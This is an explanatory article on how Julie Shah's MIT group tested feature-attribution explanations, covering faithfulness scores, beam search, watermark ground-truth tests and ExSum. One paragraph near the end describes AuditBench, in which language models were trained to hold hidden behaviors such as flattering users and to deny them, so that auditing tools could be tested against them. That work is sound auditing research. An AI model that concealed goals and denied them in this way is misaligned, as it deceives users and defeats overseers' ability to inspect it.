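# How Julie Shah's MIT group tested explanations of machine-learning models

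## Feature attribution and the scores used to judge it

A neural network learns rules from examples, and the people who train it usually cannot tell what those rules are by inspecting the trained model. Explanation methods try to address this problem. The most common kind, feature attribution, assigns each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its importance to a single prediction. For an image, these numbers form a heat map called a saliency map.

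Between 2020 and 2023, the Interactive Robotics Group at MIT, directed by the aeronautics professor Julie Shah, studied how far people should trust such explanations. Shah supervised the work and is the senior author of its five main papers. Her doctoral student Yilun Zhou is first or joint first author of all five, and Serena Booth, another doctoral student, is an author of three. The work grew out of a course project that Booth and a labmate, Ankit Shah, began in late 2019. Marco Tulio Ribeiro of Microsoft Research joined for two of the papers. He had earlier been first author of the paper that introduced LIME, one of the methods the group later tested.

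Zhou (2023), in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, the doctoral thesis that gathers the papers, explains the need for feature attribution with an invented case. A team trains a network to detect cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialized cancer center. The center contributes far more cancer cases, and it prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. The network can then reach high accuracy by detecting the timestamp, but it will miss cancers in images from hospitals that don't print one. A saliency map ought to reveal this by highlighting the corner.

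If the team already suspected the timestamp, it would hardly need a map, because it could compare the model's predictions for each image with and without the timestamp. Cues that nobody suspects are harder to find. Booth's example in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* was image resolution, which a person may not notice at all. In the same January 2022 article, Shah acknowledged that people use attribution to gain confidence in a model, but said that this confidence "is not founded unless the explanation technique is first rigorously evaluated." She added that it is "equally important to calibrate a person's trust in the explanations of the ..."

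### The methods, and three questions about them

Gradient saliency is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, or how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. A feature's importance is its coefficient in that linear model. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, which comes from a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players. This value is the average change in prediction when the feature joins a subset of the other features, taken over the possible subsets.

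Two other kinds of explanation come from inside text models. Some networks use attention weights, numbers that set how much each word contributes to the summary of a sentence, and people sometimes treat these weights as measures of the word's importance. A rationale model has a selector that picks some words and a classifier that predicts from those words alone, so many researchers treat the selected words as the explanation.

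The thesis is organized around three questions: which inputs to explain, whether the explanation is correct, and whether it is understandable. A correct explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction (many papers call this "faithful"). An understandable explanation lets people draw accurate general conclusions about the model. The group's sampling tools Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS address the choice of inputs, and its ExSum framework addresses understandability.

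An explanation can be correct without being at all understandable, as Zhou shows with a hash function, a formula that turns a file into a short string of bits that nobody can work backward from. One could correctly compute which input bits flip which output bits, but a reader would still have no idea what sort of file leads to what sort of output. An explanation that gives every bit zero importance is easy to understand but false. At the other extreme is a linear formula such as y = 10x₁ + 5x₂ + 3, where the importances 10 and 5 are correct and are all that anyone needs to know. Zhou places neural networks somewhere between the hash function and the linear formula.

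### Why correctness is hard to score

Checking whether an explanation matches how a model works requires already knowing how the model works, which would make the explanation unnecessary. Zhou called this problem circular in the July 2022 MIT News article *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*. Researchers have therefore used indirect tests instead.

A popular score compares the explanation with human judgment, for example by checking whether a rationale model selects the words that human annotators marked. A good match shows only that the explanation is plausible, because people and models can reach the same answer in different ways. A heat map centered on the tumor would satisfy a radiologist, but it would be wrong if the network used the timestamp. Zhou has the same doubt about SmoothGrad, a variant of gradient saliency promoted for its cleaner maps, because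 nobody has established that a correct map should be clean.

The other common test deletes the features with the highest attribution and records how much the prediction changes. This test is misleading when either of two features is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a model predicts "positive" if at least one of two words is present (a logical OR), and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so the test scores that word as unimportant. This redundancy is common in natural text. A review that says "great, superb and beautiful" would still be positive without any one of those adjectives.

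### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores in 2020 that soften the problem by deleting more than one word. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on a sentence x of L words, and let the explanation rank the words by importance. In the form that Zhou and Shah use,

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without its top l words) ]

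sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(only the top l words of x) ]

where both sums run over l = 0, 1, …, L. Comprehensiveness is the average drop as the important words disappear, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the average gap that remains as the important words come back into an empty sentence, so lower is better.

For example, a model might give the review "a brilliant film" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an explanation might rank "brilliant" first, "film" second and "a" third. The numbers are invented.

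| l | Top l words deleted | f | Drop | Only top l words kept | f | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a brilliant film | 0.90 | 0.00 | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | a film | 0.60 | 0.30 | brilliant | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 2 | a | 0.50 | 0.40 | brilliant film | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 3 | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.40 | a brilliant film | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.275 | | | 0.110 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.275 and sufficiency is 0.110, a difference of 0.165. Reversing the ranking, so that "a" comes first and "brilliant" last, swaps the two scores and makes the difference −0.165.

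These scores had decent empirical support. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) measured how often each of six scores rated the output of a real attribution method above random numbers. Comprehensiveness did so about three-quarters of the time, the best average of the six, and sufficiency was close behind. But random numbers are easy to beat, and the scores can disagree when comparing two serious explanations. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

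### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah (2022) argue that if a high score means a good explanation, one could search directly for the explanation with the highest score instead of computing LIME first and scoring it afterward. Their paper, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, appeared in the 2023 findings of the language-processing conference EACL. It says that an explanation e* solves a score m on an input x if m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e. Some existing methods solve a score even though they weren't designed to. For example, occlusion rates each word by how much the prediction changes when only that word is removed, so no other explanation can score higher on a test of whether deleting the top word flips the decision.

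Conversely, any attribution method can be turned into a score by measuring how close an explanation is to that method's output. The method itself then scores best by construction. Zhou and Shah call this two-way relation a duality between definitions and evaluations of explanations. They admit that using LIME to evaluate LIME looks circular, but ask why the field regards comprehensiveness so differently.

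For their experiment they took comprehensiveness minus sufficiency as the target. It depends only on how an explanation ranks the words, so a sentence of L words has at most L! explanations to compare. At 19 words, the average in their data, that is about 10¹⁷, too many to try. But the target is a sum over steps, so beam search can score a partial ranking. It tries every word in first place and keeps the B candidates with the best scores. It then tries every remaining word in second place behind each of those, again keeps the best B, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence. A last step shifts the words' values so that, as far as possible, those that count against the prediction are negative.

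The model was RoBERTa, a pretrained language network, in a version fine-tuned to classify short movie-review sentences as positive or negative. With B = 100, Zhou and Shah obtained these averages on the test set:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
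| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. A search that optimizes a score should get the best result on it, but its speed is more surprising. With B = 1, which means taking the best next word each time, the search reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds, while LIME took 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649. The reported times for wide beams differ. At B = 100, the paper gives 4.37 seconds and Zhou gives 41 in the thesis. This matters little in practice, since beams wider than 10 added less than 0.01 to the score.

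### The Goodhart objection

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Here the search might find explanations that score well on the exact formula without capturing what it is meant to measure. It might also exploit quirks of the model, such as a word whose deletion matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence. Zhou and Shah address these concerns with experiments.

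To address the first worry, they scored every method on four other measures. Flipping the model's decision required deleting 25.2% of the words in beam search's order, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 36.1% for SHAP. Deleting only beam search's top-ranked word flipped 25.0% of decisions, about the same as for LIME (25.5%) and occlusion (26.4%). On the correlation between a word's attribution and the effect of deleting it alone, beam search (0.438) came third, behind LIME (0.527) and occlusion, which scores a perfect 1 by design. A random ranking scored best on the fourth measure, and they rejected that measure as flawed. So beam search did not fail on measures other than the one it optimized. But all four measures are based on the idea that removing or restoring an important word should move the prediction, so success on them is weaker evidence than success on four independent tests.

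To test the second worry, that the explanations were built on freak cases, they added random noise to the rankings. Such an explanation should score much worse once words swap places. The beam-search scores fell slightly faster than the others on two measures, but stayed the best on comprehensiveness even under heavy shuffling. They also compared attributions with human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LIME, 0.35 for beam search and 0.30 for SHAP. This comparison assumes that an accurate sentiment model relies on sentiment words, which is reasonable for movie reviews, but agreement with human judgment shows only that an explanation is plausible. In a last check, on training data altered so that the right answer was known, beam search did roughly as well as the other methods.

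Zhou and Shah conclude that the objection mostly fails and recommend their method for general use. Their evidence comes from one sentiment model and one dataset. The method only ranks words by importance, so it doesn't show whether the first word matters slightly more than the second or ten times as much.

### What deletion does to the score

A deeper problem affects every method in the table. Deleting words leaves fragments like "The is", which were not in the model's training data, and Zhou concedes that it is unclear how far to trust a score based on predictions for such inputs. In images, the experimenter has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and that choice can determine which method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple linear model in *Back to the Baseline*. Occlusion and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods if the experimenter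 replaces the pixels with zeros, while gradient saliency is among the optimal methods if the experimenter adds random noise instead.

The best attainable score also differs between models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two toy models of four inputs, all switched on. The OR model adds 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is on and 0.3 if either of the last two is. The AND model has the same weights but requires both inputs of a pair. In the OR model, deleting only one input of a pair has no effect, and no ranking can raise comprehensiveness above 0.6. In the AND model, the best ranking reaches 0.925. Both scores are averages over the deletions only, leaving out the step where l = 0. Redundancy is therefore still a problem after averaging, because it lowers the best attainable score.

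Real networks differ as much. On short restaurant and shop reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They propose rescaling each score between its lowest and highest attainable values, which they find with a beam search inspired by Zhou and Shah's. Rescaling changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations but largely preserved the ranking of the attribution methods. This objection therefore probably does little to weaken the comparison in the table, which stays within one model.

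An objection that Zhou and Shah raise themselves still applies. When someone measures a classifier's accuracy, the correct labels are hidden from the classifier, so it cannot look them up. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are computed from only the input, the explanation and the model's predictions. An attribution method has access to all of these, so it can use a search to optimize the score directly. To withhold the answer from the method, an experimenter would have to know in advance which features the model relies on, and nobody knows this for a network trained on ordinary data.

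## Testing feature attribution on data with a known answer

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues get around this problem by altering the data before training. They make the natural cues useless and add one of their own, so that a network can reach high accuracy only by using the added cue. A correct explanation of a highly accurate network should therefore identify that cue.

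### Forcing a network to use a chosen cue

The procedure starts with ordinary labeled images, such as photographs of two similar birds. The experimenters keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original photograph then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the new label is random, so nothing in the photograph helps to predict it.

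Next they add a manipulation that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image now labeled positive. They train a network on some of these images and test it on the rest. A network that ignores the watermark should get about half of the test images right. One that gets 95% right must be detecting the watermark, since the chance of guessing 190 out of 200 correctly is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

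The pixels that a manipulation changes are its effective region. To measure how much of a saliency map falls on a set of pixels F, the group uses the attribution percentage,

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

where sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. A map that spreads its attribution evenly gives 40% to a region covering 40% of the image. If the network can use only the manipulation, the group expects close to 100%, however small the region is.

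A missing watermark can be evidence too. If positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom, a network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever there is no watermark there. The correct map for a negative image would then highlight an empty strip at the top, but a test that counted only the bottom watermark as correct would score this map as wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure Attr% on the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the manipulations could change.

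Earlier tests gave weaker guarantees about which features a model used. In 2020 Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from birds on images where the background always matched the animal. Because the network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, they concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. Since either cue was enough, a map that highlighted the dog might have been right, an ambiguity that random labels remove.

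### Saliency maps of bird photographs

For the image tests, the group trained ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, from scratch. They collected 1,200 Flickr photographs of each of eight bird species and paired species that such a network easily confuses, like the common tern and Forster's tern. The five manipulations were a text watermark, blurring around the edges, dimming in the center, a stripe of shifted color and a stripe of random pixels. The five saliency methods were gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP and GradCAM, which builds its map from the responses of the network's convolutional filters.

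The group trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with one manipulation applied to the positive images only. Of these, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. No saliency method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution for them on the manipulated regions. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% on regions that covered 40% of the image. Most methods barely matched a random map, as MIT News reported, and some did worse in places.

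The methods often detected the effect of a watermark's presence better than the effect of its absence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the network checks for a watermark and predicts "negative" by default if it finds none. LIME can also hide a watermark and measure how the prediction changes, but it can't easily add a missing one. The attribution map for a negative prediction may therefore mislead people about the reason for the prediction.

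In 100 further runs, the group kept the manipulated region the same and varied how visible the manipulation was, for example by enlarging the watermark's font. SHAP gave watermarks more attribution as they became easier to see, while the other combinations of method and manipulation showed no consistent trend. SHAP's trend is a drawback in an auditing tool, because people most need help with cues they can't see themselves.

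Another experiment made the photograph partly useful again by raising r above 0.5. There is then no single correct way to divide the credit, but Shapley's rule sets a limit. Treat the photograph and the manipulation as two players, and the network's accuracy as the payout. Suppose that r = 0.8 and the network is always right. Its accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the photograph alone, and 1 with the manipulation, whether or not it also has the photograph. At the limit of 0.8,

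value of the manipulation = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

value of the photograph = ½ [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15

so at least 0.7 of the credit should go to the manipulation. For a perfect classifier and any r from 0.5 to 1, the bound is 1.5 − r.

Across 120 networks, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as it should. Gradient saliency followed the permitted range only on images that had the watermark. For the other manipulations, even SHAP didn't show the trend. This result isn't strong evidence, however, because the bound divides a network's accuracy between two players, while SHAP divides a single prediction among thousands of pixels, and the two divisions need not agree.

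### Attention and rationales in beer reviews

For text, the group took 12,000 reviews from the BeerAdvocate website and gave them random labels. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so only the articles were useful for predicting the label. A network with attention learned this task with over 97% accuracy, but it gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

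This is less puzzling because the network processes the review in both directions before it computes attention, so the vector at each position also holds information about nearby words. Attention to "hops" may therefore capture information about the article before it.

A harder version included decoys. The group split each review in half and let the articles depend on the label in one half only. In the other half, every article became the same randomly chosen word. They trained 11 networks on each dataset, all with over 97% accuracy:

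| Dataset | Attention on informative articles | Their share of words | Attention on decoys | Their share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles informative | 10.3% ± 2.4 | 7.9% | – | – |
| Only first half informative | 15.9% ± 25.7 | 4.1% | 5.9% ± 4.0 | 3.8% |
| Only second half informative | 12.0% ± 8.4 | 3.8% | 12.6% ± 9.3 | 4.1% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the runs. One network trained on first-half articles attended only to the informative articles, but this pattern disappeared on retraining. Anyone who had looked only at that network would have rated attention far too highly.

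Rationale models did much better at first. The group tested two types, setting them to select 7% to 15% of the words. All the models found the articles almost perfectly, except one network that tended to select the opening words of each review. With decoys, the models still selected almost only articles but sometimes chose decoys and missed informative articles. The type trained by reinforcement learning did this most. The classifier may ignore some of the selected words. If it ignores the decoys, a reader would wrongly conclude that they had influenced the prediction.

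### The repeat with attribution methods for text

Zhou and Shah later ran a similar test on movie reviews, using the methods from their work on solvable scores. After randomizing the labels, they inserted a telltale word at the start or end of each review, inserted a whole sentence, or replaced common words throughout. If k words carry the cue, precision is the fraction of them that appear among the method's k top-ranked words. These are the results when both classes received a cue:

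| Method | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The replacements affected 27% of the words on average. In a positive review, for example, every article became "the" and every "in" or "at" became "on". According to Zhou and Shah, beam search had lower precision because deleting a word like "the" doesn't put "a" in its place, so it doesn't reconstruct a review of the other class.

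The low scores may make the methods look worse than they are. High accuracy proves that the network uses some of the replaced words, but it could ignore others, such as the punctuation marks. A method that correctly ranked the ignored words low would then score lower on precision. This problem doesn't affect the test on articles in the beer reviews, because the group added up the attention on all of them.

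### Whether the surrounding pixels deserve credit

The image tests have a similar weakness. Pixels outside the joint effective region carry no information about the label on their own, but they may still help the network detect the manipulation. The center of an image could be dark because the experimenters dimmed it, because the bird is black, or because the photo was taken at dusk. Comparing the center with its surroundings helps distinguish these cases.

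Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from a feature that is related. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a minimal example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). The target Y and a nuisance variable X₂ are independent, and the model sees X₂ and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y. It gives both inputs the same weight, although X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y. They suggest that lighting could play this role in images.

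The 100% target is therefore probably too strict for dimming, blurring and color shifts. If a network compares two areas, a map that credits both is correct. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how much their networks relied on the surroundings, so we can't tell how much of SHAP's missing 31% was a mistake. The objection is weaker for watermarks, which a network can recognize mostly from their own pixels, and it doesn't apply to the first beer-review test, since "the" is recognizable without any context.

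Haufe and colleagues count it as a fault when a method highlights a suppressor, because people take a highlighted feature to be connected with the label. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient saliency can all highlight features that aren't. Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because removing X₂ from the example makes the prediction worse. A map that spreads over the whole photograph is also little help to someone looking for an artifact, even if it describes the model correctly.

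A simpler possibility is that the maps highlight whatever stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was no longer correlated with the animal.

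All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, even for networks trained on images without one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in attribution to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

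This casts doubt even on the successes in the bird tests. SHAP worked best on watermarks, particularly large ones, as one would expect if it responded partly to sharp edges. The bird tests had no networks for which the watermark was useless, so they can't rule out that explanation.

### Artificial cues and the "dry run"

A watermark on randomly labeled birds is very different from the subtle artifacts in a hospital's data. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to make more realistic cues, and Zhou and Shah acknowledge that such tests cover only the kinds of ground truth that an experimenter can induce. The group presents the tests as "unit tests", minimal checks that a method ought to pass, so failing one is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing guarantees little about real data. Haufe and colleagues likewise think that artificial benchmarks can refute a method by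 counterexample but only partly validate one.

Each method has its own definition, and none of the definitions mentions finding watermarks, so a defender could say that each method answers its own question. Zhou and colleagues accept that the definitions differ, but they argue that calling the resulting numbers "importance" needs a justification, and that an explanation is bad under any definition if it highlights features that the model ignores. I think their argument is a sound objection to how people use the methods, since people do use them to look for watermarks, but it doesn't show that the numbers are mathematically wrong.

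They advise developers to "dry run" an explanation method before using it on the real model, by training models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and checking that the method highlights those features. A hospital worried about timestamps could add them to randomly labeled X-rays so that only the timestamps predict the labels. Given what Clark and colleagues found, it should also train a model for which the timestamp is useless and see whether the two models' maps differ. A dry run can't test for artifacts that nobody has thought of.

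### Later tests and impossibility proofs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied unexpected artifacts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background gave away one class. For hand X-rays with a tag, they compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Maps of networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But maps of networks that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a user could easily raise a false alarm. All the attribution methods performed poorly on blur. When the inspected images had no tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong with the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however,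 proposes a different measure, by which some explanations may reveal unknown artifacts.

Some of the trouble is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline inputs. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the credit for its own effect.

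With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f. A model that is flat around x but 1 above its average there gets an attribution of 1, although small changes to the feature don't change its output. A model that is steep at x but equal to its average there gets 0. The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any two local behaviors with respect to a feature, a sufficiently flexible class of models includes a model with each behavior such that both have the same attribution for that feature. No test based on the attribution alone can then guarantee telling the two behaviors apart better than random guessing.

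That is a worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain. But in experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying whether a network was sensitive to a feature. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image experiments tested for sensitivity to single pixels, which is harder than finding a whole watermark. They advise defining the question exactly and then querying the model many times with altered inputs.

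SHAP's lead on ResNet-34 may not extend to newer networks either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared thirteen attribution methods on eight vision models, including transformers, the design behind most current AI systems. The rankings from convolutional networks did not fully hold for transformers, and no method was best on every measure.

Researchers now also use known answers to test tools for language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, without using the network's internal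 activity. Sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into more interpretable features, gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For example, they raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8.

The results depended heavily on how the behavior got into the model. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and then trained more thoroughly not to confess, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that implanted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's success on implanted behaviors carries over to the others.

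## ExSum: checking what people conclude from explanations

Even a correct attribution describes only one prediction, while people usually want to know how the model behaves in general. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) examine how people generalize from explanations of single predictions. Their first example is a film review that calls a script "still memorable for some great one-liners." A sentiment classifier correctly labels the review positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, SHAP gives "memorable" an attribution of 0.48, the highest in the sentence, and gives "for" only −0.02. A reader could easily conclude that strongly positive words matter a lot to the model and that words like "for" don't.

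Researchers measure a model's accuracy on many reviews, because even a coin flip would get a single positive review right half the time. This model recognizes 97.6% of the positive ones. ExSum, short for "explanation summary", is a way of testing conclusions about explanations just as thoroughly.

### Turning a conclusion into a rule

An ExSum rule consists of two functions of u, where u is one occurrence of a word in one sentence. The function a(u) equals 1 if the rule applies to u and 0 otherwise, and b(u) gives a range that the word's attribution e(u) should fall in. In the "memorable" example, the rule applies to words at least as positive as "memorable", according to sentiment scores that come with the dataset, and the range is [0.48, 1].

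To score a rule, draw a random sentence and then a random word u from it. Draw another word v in the same way. Then

coverage = P( a(u) = 1 )

validity = P( e(u) is in b(u), given a(u) = 1 )

sharpness = 1 − P( e(v) is in b(u) and e(v) ≠ e(u), given a(u) = 1 )

Coverage is the share of words that the rule applies to, and validity is the share of those words whose attributions fall in the predicted range. Sharpness is high if few other words have attributions in that range. The condition e(v) ≠ e(u) keeps a rule from losing sharpness just because a value such as zero is very common.

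The "memorable" rule covers 1.6% of words. Its sharpness is 99.8%, because only 0.2% of all attributions reach 0.48, but its validity is 3.1%. Strongly positive words are therefore about fifteen times as likely as other words to reach 0.48, yet the rule is wrong for 97% of them. Widening the range to [−0.01, 1] raises validity to 90.4% but lowers sharpness to 28.6%, because 71.4% of all words fall within that range. The validity expected by chance is 100% minus the sharpness.

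A single rule rarely describes enough of a model's behavior, so users combine several in order of precedence. If a rule for positive adjectives ranks above a rule for all positive words, the first rule's range applies to the adjectives and the second's to the remaining positive words. A catch-all rule at the bottom can bring coverage to 100%. Users write the rules in a graphical interface, which can automatically adjust a threshold or range to reach a target score.

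### Generalizing from a few film reviews

In their first case study, Zhou and colleagues used SHAP to explain a RoBERTa classifier. They wrote rules using 300 sentences from film reviews and tested them on another 1,910.

They began by simulating what people might conclude from 1, 10 or 30 explanations. A "belief-guided" reader expects positive words to have high attributions and stop words (punctuation and very common words like "the") to have attributions within ±0.05, then adjusts these expectations to fit the examples. A "data-only" reader sets each group's range to the middle 90% of the attributions observed. A "word-by-word" reader makes a separate rule for every word. The table gives each rule's average validity on the test sentences when the examples were chosen at random, with the validity expected by chance in parentheses.

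| Simulated reader | 1 example | 10 examples | 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-guided, positive words | 63% (43%) | 71% (48%) | 66% (44%) |
| Belief-guided, stop words | 58% (47%) | 56% (44%) | 57% (45%) |
| Data-only, positive words | 45% (44%) | 75% (68%) | 82% (74%) |
| Data-only, stop words | 73% (67%) | 84% (75%) | 86% (76%) |
| Word-by-word | 41% (32%) | 68% (52%) | 78% (61%) |

Conclusions from one example were unreliable and varied greatly with the choice of example. More examples helped the data-only reader but not the belief-guided one. Zhou and colleagues warn that strong prior beliefs can mislead people. But the belief-guided rules had narrower ranges. With 30 examples, the belief-guided rule for positive words beat chance by 22 percentage points, while the data-only rule beat it by 8, so the belief was often wrong but still informative. The word-by-word reader ended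 up with more than 500 rules, which gave similar words very different ranges.

### Nine rules for a sentiment classifier

Zhou and colleagues then wrote their own set of rules, aiming for 90% validity:

| Words | Range | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
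| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.10 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 (average) | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words with no sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |

On the test sentences, the full set of nine carefully tuned rules had 89.4% validity and 26.2% sharpness. That validity is less than 16 points above the roughly 74% expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues call this only a crude understanding of the explanations.

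The rules still revealed a few patterns that a reader could easily miss. For example, the rules for negative words were sharper, which suggests that these words affect the model's predictions more strongly than positive ones. *Unpacking black-box models* (Zewe, 2022) reports Zhou's guess that reviewers try to be polite when they criticize a film, which would make a blunt word a stronger sign of a negative review.

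More surprisingly, stop words should have almost no effect on sentiment, but their SHAP values fell within ±0.05 only 64% of the time, and some had more influence than strongly positive or negative words. The values also tended to be positive. Zhou and colleagues think this is because SHAP masks words to compute its values, and the model predicts a more negative sentiment for sentences made ungrammatical by missing stop words. The finding may therefore reflect how the model handles broken sentences more than how it handles ordinary reviews.

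### Question pairs

The second case study used LIME on a BERT classifier that predicts whether two questions have the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues wrote 11 rules from 500 question pairs and tested them on about 40,000 more. The rules had 90.0% validity and 29.1% sharpness. For comparison, they automatically built a range around each word's average attribution. This produced more than 2,000 rules, which covered 82.3% of the words in the test pairs and had 84.4% validity at about the same sharpness.

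A range can also depend on other words. If a word appears in both questions, one would expect its two attributions to be similar. A margin of 0.07 on either side was enough for 90% validity when the model predicted that the questions had different meanings, but the margin had to be 0.18 when it predicted that they had the same meaning.

Positive predictions were harder to summarize in other ways too. For words that appeared in only one question, the range from −0.35 to 0.01 worked well for negative predictions, so these words mostly pushed the model toward "different", as they should. For positive predictions, no range had both 90% validity and 10% sharpness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model predicts "different" by default, and that small changes to two unrelated questions don't affect that prediction. A prediction of "same" requires every part of both questions to fit, so the importance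 of a word depends on the rest of the sentence.

### What the scores leave open

No users took part in either case study. Zhou and colleagues wrote the rules themselves, spending about three hours on each set, and measured how well the rules predicted attributions. Someone else might find better rules, so a low score doesn't prove that the explanations are impossible to summarize.

Low sharpness also has several possible causes. The model may use the same word differently in different contexts, the attribution method may produce erratic numbers, or the rules may lack a word feature that would explain the variation. The two case studies can't separate these causes, because the model, the task and the attribution method all changed between them. A smaller experiment in the paper had the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues expected that negating a review would reverse the prediction, but it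 did so only 30.4% of the time. In the failures they print, the program that rewrote the reviews had often negated an irrelevant phrase or produced no negation.

The scores also don't measure whether the attributions are correct. If a method gave every word an attribution of zero, a single rule would achieve 100% coverage, validity and sharpness. ExSum is therefore useful only alongside tests of correctness.

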